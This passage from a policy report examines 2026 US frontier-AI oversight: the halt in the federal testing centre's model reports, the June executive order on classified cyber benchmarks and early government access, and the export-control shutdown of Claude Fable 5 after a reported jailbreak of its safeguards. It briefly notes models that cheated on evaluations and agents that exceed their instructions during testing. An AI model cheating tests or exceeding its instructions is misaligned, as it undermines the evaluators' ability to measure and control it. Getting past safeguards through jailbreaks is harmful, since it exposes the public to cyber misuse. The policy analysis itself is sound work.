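| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well behind the strongest models on cyber tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The centre and AISI had also published reports on their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. With those two, at least five reports were public when NIST gave its figure, about one for every eight evaluations. The ratio is rough because NIST did not define what counts as one evaluation and the first DeepSeek report covers three models.

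The later reports include American models, but as the standard for judging Chinese ones. In the September 2025 study, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The pattern has an innocent explanation, because anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the result, while a developer that lends an unreleased model will want its secrets kept. Still, the public learned more about faults in foreign models than about faults in the models Americans use most.

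The centre's duties include American competitiveness, which also makes its findings easier to distrust. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, it concluded that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this with an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had stayed about the same, and suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda. Different tests can produce different gaps without any bias, and DeepSeek had its own reasons for claiming that its model matched the latest American ones. But the centre will still find it hard to persuade sceptics, particularly where it uses private tests. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training models on them, but it also means that outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

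### The halt in public reports

According to Gold, the centre deleted the 5 May announcement a few days later because the White House said it would conflict with an executive order that Trump was planning to sign.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by the Hindustan Times. The sources mainly described a contest over who would control testing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

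Gold reports that some officials wanted to send testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a classified benchmark, while others thought that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work. OpenAI sided with the centre and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. A developer may well prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could delay a release without having to explain why.

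Accounts differ on how far the restrictions went. In June the *Journal* reported that the centre was still testing models and coordinating with other agencies. By late August Gold's sources said that officials had told it to stop communicating with the public and had barred it even from meeting with other agencies. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that is too broad, because the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July, after the order to stop. In October the centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven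 Uplift*, 2026).

The centre kept publishing advice on how to test models but nearly stopped publishing reports on particular ones. This changed less for American models than it seems to, because the centre had not published a full evaluation of any American model under the CAISI name.

### Directors, money and questions from Congress

The centre also lost its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then also served as the centre's acting director. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer, but by late August Gold was describing him as a former adviser to the centre.

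Published figures for the centre's budget vary because of a loan. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years, which makes about $15 million for 2026. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the budget at one-eighth of AISI's, whereas Transformer includes it and says AISI has almost six times as much. Transformer also found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have reported its findings privately, but the comparison suggests that AISI got more out of its access to American models than the American centre did.

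In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick about the missing director. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain, in an unclassified reply, how it decided to limit access to advanced models. They argued that a testing process needed a basis in law (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

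### Reporting to the White House

In October the White House was planning to move three senior officials from the centre into its own offices. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by *The Information*. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

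On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. It cited two former officials, who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings on cyber attacks or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider effort to leave model safety to executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. An informal reporting line makes such interference with findings harder to detect, because there may be no written instruction for Congress or a court to examine.

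Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Their case has some merit, because the centre had little influence while it was independent. Its staff appear to have tested Claude Fable 5 shortly before the government's export-control order took the model offline, but Transformer found that their results had hardly affected the decision. The president's advisers might at least listen to testers who work near them.

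Critics can cite the halt in publication, which Cairncross helped to order, and he would now supervise some of the centre's senior staff. He was therefore willing to keep results from the public, though nobody has shown that he or anyone else altered one. The promised benefits had not arrived by the time of the Associated Press report, when the centre still had its $10 million and no permanent director.

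Congress could strengthen the centre without moving it closer to the president. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, partly because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and promised closer oversight of AI companies, but had not agreed on its form.

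## The June 2026 executive order: classified tests and early government access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the security agencies a leading part in testing frontier models through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order provides for a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government early access to the most capable models. A week later, officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing model assessments.

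An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot place new duties on private companies unless a law already allows it, which is one reason the parts of this order about developers are voluntary.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he rejected it a few hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

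Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry and thought the two versions were otherwise much the same. BGR lobbies for businesses, so its account of who persuaded the president deserves more caution than its comparison of the texts.

### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, which contains the rules for developers, gave three departments until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The departments are the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA, roughly the American equivalent of GCHQ) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

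The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order's grammar leaves some doubt about whether the director is deciding the level of the threshold or the status of a particular model. Lawyers and policy researchers generally read it as the status of a model. On either reading, the other officials can advise the director but cannot overrule him.

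The same departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets developers ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing an AI model. Officials therefore cannot use the order to justify a licensing system, but they can still restrict a model under other laws, as they did when they used export controls against Claude Fable 5.

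### Thirty days before the partners get the model

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", and the public may have to wait much longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a window before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes a programme for sharing models before the public gets them, with government access "for up to 30 days before release".

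Suppose a company plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government could have the model from 30 January, 30 days before the banks and power companies and 91 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government would get it on 1 April, a month after the banks and power companies.

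The difference matters because the trusted partners are supposed to use their early access to repair their systems. A government that gets the model before anyone else outside the company can test it first and help decide who should have it next. However, the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. It also sets no window for a company that releases a model to the public without choosing any partners.

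### One model's path through the process

The same imagined company must first decide whether to approach the government. It may not know whether its model is covered, because the threshold is classified, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out. The order lets companies approach the government while a model is still under development but does not specify a stage. If the company kept the model for its own staff, there would be no planned release to partners from which to count the 30 days. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien wants the NSA to test such internal models too, because companies often use their strongest models long before releasing them.

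If the company does apply, the agencies run the benchmark. The order does not specify which version of the model they test, whether its safeguards are off, or how much computing they may use on each attempt. Both the version and the amount of computing affected the results in AISI's tests, so the same model might fall above or below the threshold depending on choices that the public cannot see. The order also does not require another test if the company continues training the model afterwards.

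The NSA's director then decides whether the model is covered. There is no deadline, no published appeal process and no general duty to give reasons, although the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The final section of the order says that it creates no enforceable rights, so the company could not rely on it in court.

The company then negotiates the terms of access. The order mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against dishonest insiders, intellectual property and limits on use, but leaves the details to the framework. It is unclear whether the classified test counts towards the 30 days or comes before them. If it counts and takes two weeks, the government has only about two more weeks to study what the model can do.

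If testers find that a model can break into power companies without human help, the order gives them no power to delay its release and does not require the developer to fix anything. Theo Bearman, another contributor to Rosen and O'Brien's collection, wants the framework to include clear expectations of what developers will do about such findings before they pass a model on. The developer might cooperate anyway, particularly if it wants federal contracts or fears a compulsory order. Ropes & Gray expect that voluntary rules with many participants could become the standard by which people judge every developer.

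The company and the government then choose the trusted partners, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. It does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree, whether a company may favour its own customers, or how long the partners keep their advantage. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. These organisations often have few security staff. Jam Kraprayoon, also writing in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, warns that access will not make them safer without suitable tools and people to help install those tools.

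After the partners have had access, the company can release the model to the public whenever it likes. A rival that never approached the government can also release an equally capable model whenever it likes. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned that there could be gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or the review is too short.

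### A finished framework that few people have read

The framework could answer many of these questions. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and arranged to discuss it with companies on 4 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish the framework, although it was not classified, unlike the benchmark and threshold.

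Early reports differed on whether developers had seen the framework. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports could be right if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If it did, the largest developers would have had little to learn from it.

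Smaller developers were at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House showed the framework to selected companies in August and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. The companies left out had to decide whether to take part in a process whose terms their larger competitors already knew. Early access for trusted partners also poses a particular problem for companies that publish their models' weights, because a single leak from a partner would amount to a release.

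In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework's secrecy, amid allegations that it could hide manipulation and corruption. Nobody had publicly proved those allegations, but the government could not easily disprove them without releasing the document. On 9 September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), praised the administration's efforts on AI and demanded a transparent process.

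CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 6 October, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were asking about it. It appears to have remained secret in early December.

### Whether the threshold needs to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark's tasks. A hard test of hacking ability may use flaws or methods that only the NSA knows, and publishing the test would reveal them to criminals and hostile states. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, or adjust it to score just below the threshold. An adversary who knew the threshold could infer which abilities American officials found hardest to defend against.

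These reasons for secrecy apply less to a general description of the threshold. Medical examiners keep their questions secret but tell candidates what they need to know. OpenAI publishes a description of its own Critical level, and AISI says how many steps its simulated attacks involve without giving away the solutions. A hostile government can find out what its own models can do by testing them, without knowing the American threshold.

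Training to the test is also a smaller worry in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to take part. Each company that does take part can infer roughly where the threshold lies from the decisions on its own models, and a large developer that submits several models a year will learn more than a newcomer. Secrecy is therefore least effective against the companies most likely to build covered models. The case for classified tests also does not justify withholding an unclassified framework on access periods and the choice of partners.

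The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director has a part in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. This slightly overstates his control, since three departments share the work on the benchmark, but the concern about mistakes is sound. Even AISI's careful tests have included a faulty router setting and models that cheated. The public knows about these problems because AISI reported them, but a similar mistake in a classified benchmark might go unnoticed for years if the few people allowed to see it had all helped to build it.

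### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation proposes to fix the benchmark by bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. It suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

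The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon. The delay would depend on what the centres were asked to do. The 30-day window contains about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. If an assessor spent five working days repeating the tests on each model, the agencies would lose almost a quarter of the window unless they could work at the same time as the assessor. Checking the benchmark once or twice a year instead would not use any of the window, but it would miss mistakes in individual tests.

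A more serious weakness is that the centres are independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which pays them and includes the NSA. They may hesitate to criticise the department that renews their contracts. Still, a second group of experts with access to the classified material would improve the chance of finding errors, especially if it could report to Congress as well as the Pentagon.

The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could compare its case with the rules. Writing the criteria would take time, and strict ones might exclude an organisation that urgently needed help. The government would not have to publish the partners' names, and doing so could show thieves where to steal a powerful model.

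### An agency that both repairs and exploits flaws

The NSA helps protect American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. When it finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, who can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. In the best-known example, the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years before outsiders obtained its code for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used the code to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

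The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests of different agencies). Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, the process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. An agency that finds one reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to respond. If the agencies cannot agree, the case goes to a review board whose members come from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. The board votes if it cannot reach consensus, and an agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council.

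The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board decides on disclosure, the manufacturer should normally be told about the flaw within seven working days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must review the case every year. The charter describes disclosure as the right choice in the vast majority of cases.

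Early access to a covered model could give the NSA many more such choices, because it could use those 30 days to find flaws in other companies' software, either to repair them or to exploit them. The order does not mention the equities process, though the process should apply in principle. Under its charter, however, agreements with private companies can restrict what the government discloses, and the order provides for confidentiality agreements with developers. The process also allows five working days for comments on each flaw, so reviews could fall behind if a model found hundreds in a week.

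The director's decision also affects his own agency's interests, because designating a model as covered opens the way for the government to get early access to it. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum that told national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. This doesn't show that the NSA has misused a model, and the agency's experience of breaking into networks helps it judge whether a model can do the same. In Britain, however, AISI runs the tests rather than GCHQ.

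### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Trump also ordered the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI developers and operators of essential services can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, check which reports are genuine, decide which flaws need attention first, and help distribute patches. Coordination saves work because companies searching the same program with similar models might otherwise each report the same flaw to its maintainers.

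The order does not specify whether the NSA must send the clearinghouse the flaws it finds during early access. Such a requirement would limit the agency's freedom to keep them to itself.

Ropes & Gray warn that a court could demand participants' vulnerability data in a later lawsuit, and advise companies to check whether an existing law on sharing cyber information protects them. The Congressional Research Service adds that a federal store of sensitive information would attract attackers. On 9 July, a week after the deadline, the Service still described the clearinghouse as a plan and noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. It is unclear how much of the clearinghouse was working by December.

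### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee them. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text.

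The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical threats and models that enter computer systems in ways their developers did not intend. But it relies on companies to police themselves, whereas the order at least provides for government tests. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction from the June order. An auditor may see more of a company's internal work than the NSA would in 30 days, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

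Officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX representing its subsidiary xAI. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and aimed to have their board committees meet by the same date. More than two months after the signing, the companies had agreed dates for their main promises but had not yet shown that they had kept them.

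On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of essential services and AI companies. The force must also report on the opportunities and risks of AI within 120 days, so by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

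By 8 November, the White House had said that Trump had formally established the Force and asked his science advisers for a separate report on risks, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Justice Department had set up its own task force, whose duties include being the department's main contact with Clayton's group, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. The published descriptions of the Force do not specify whether Clayton can question the NSA director's decisions on covered models or can release the framework.

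## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary order on frontier models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a government licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the licence requirement as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

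### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed certain questions about cyber security and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had shared the earlier Mythos Preview with defenders.

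Later that week, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it by phone, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

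News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

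Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, can count as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export". The rule exists because people can take what they learn to other countries. A chip company that shows a secret design to a visiting engineer has given it away, just as it would by sending the drawings abroad.

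Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a model. Under the order, an answer from Fable 5 to a Canadian programmer in Seattle on a temporary visa would have been an export to Canada, but the same answer to a Canadian with permanent US residence would not have been. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that such a control could keep the model from some of the researchers needed to fix it.

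The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An online service can estimate where a user is, but location does not reveal citizenship. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so Anthropic may know the business customer but not the employee who typed the question. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

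This makes the order an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the reported method as easily as a foreign criminal could. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept offering Fable 5 to Americans with the same weakness in its safeguards. The order blocked the jailbreak completely only because Anthropic could not sort them.

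### The legal basis

Early accounts disagree about the order's legal basis because they were written without access to the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, for example, pointed to Commerce's power over exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it relies on two other provisions.

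Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, takes effect immediately and privately, without public consultation. Commerce had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

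The second provision fits the order poorly because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, whereas Lutnick's licence requirement also covered civilians in countries such as Norway. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

It is also doubtful whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might control. The first and clearest is the weights, because anyone who obtains them has the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. The second is the model's answers, some of which might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as equipment for cyber attacks. That argument would cover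 only dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. The third and broadest is any access to the running model.

Treating access as an export conflicts with Commerce's past advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

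Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can work back from object code to the programmer's source code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation should not make access an export. The comparison is persuasive, although Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The distillation argument would also apply to every leading American model that foreigners can use, so it does not explain why Commerce picked these two.

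No court ruled on whether Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that it had. Spencer Fane, the company's law firm, reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once access returned.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the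 process used for licence applications. His answer explains the usual practice for such letters, but not whether the act's separate rules for emerging technologies applied.

### How serious the reported jailbreak was

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side publicly. He said that a trusted partner had shown officials the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said that the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon and that the government had imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. Sacks had clashed with Anthropic before. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

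Kessler denied the order was based on a phone call and said it followed the government's own evaluation. When the committee asked whether his Bureau had done the analysis, he referred to the Commerce Department's testing centre. Transformer had earlier reported that the centre's results hardly affected the decision.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a small number of minor software flaws, all already known. After two more weeks of checking, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

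If these results are right, the reported jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale, but two outside experts gave its conclusion some support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said they did not involve mass exploitation of the model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke to technical staff involved and concluded that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Both had signed a letter against the order, so they were not neutral, but they had the expertise to judge the evidence.

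The government's worry does not depend entirely on those particular flaws, because Fable 5 had the full abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards and a small gap could matter if someone widened it. Anthropic replies that it left a safety margin by making its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets past the outer edge reaches only low-risk help. It places Amazon's finding in that margin. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, but The Stack reported that AISI's testers had claimed substantial progress towards one on the day of release. Officials therefore had some reason to expect worse jailbreaks later, though the one that prompted the order was weak evidence of an emergency.

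### The return in stages

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic. Some websites had wrongly reported that it came back around 18 June, and some of them said it had nationality checks. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) published the claim but withdrew it on 22 June because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended.

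On 26 June a letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies on an attached list. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The more dangerous version came back first because the government could choose who received it.

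Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

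Anthropic had also trained a stricter classifier. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The figure does not show how well the classifier would stop a new method. Anthropic says that researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

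Anthropic admits that the stricter classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it did not publish how often. When the classifier wrongly blocks a programmer's request, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. If it wrongly blocked only 1% of a million harmless requests, 10,000 would go to the weaker model. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms over time.

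Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. If the two sides had had an agreed scale in June, they could have argued about a specific score instead of exchanging words like "minor" and "weapon".

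### What the order achieved and what it cost

The order led Anthropic to strengthen its filter and promise closer cooperation within 18 days, after the company had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But officials had barely tried persuasion. According to CEPA, a research organisation that works on transatlantic relations, the shutdown came within 24 hours of Amazon's complaint. Both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so the problem was not a lack of early access.

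Many defenders thought the order made them less safe. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter that Stamos organised, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that American companies would strip useful defensive abilities from their models to avoid similar punishment. Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier's extra false alarms partly support her argument. The order affected even the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos model, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

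The loss to defenders is easy to overstate, however. If other public models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, defenders could use those models for similar work during the shutdown. They lost the harder work that only Mythos 5 could do and the time spent moving their software to another model and back.

The order showed allies how easily an American decision could cut off their access to frontier models. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". The law professor Théodore Christakis disagreed, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate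 move against Europe or another ally. His reading fits the shutdown, which also cut off Americans. The partial clearance on 26 June is harder to defend, because it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations and left allies waiting. At a G7 meeting, leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Grenada Chronicle.

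The order also changed how other developers release models. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step and said such reviews should not become the long-term default. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Lutnick's first letter contained neither published criteria nor evidence that Anthropic could contest.

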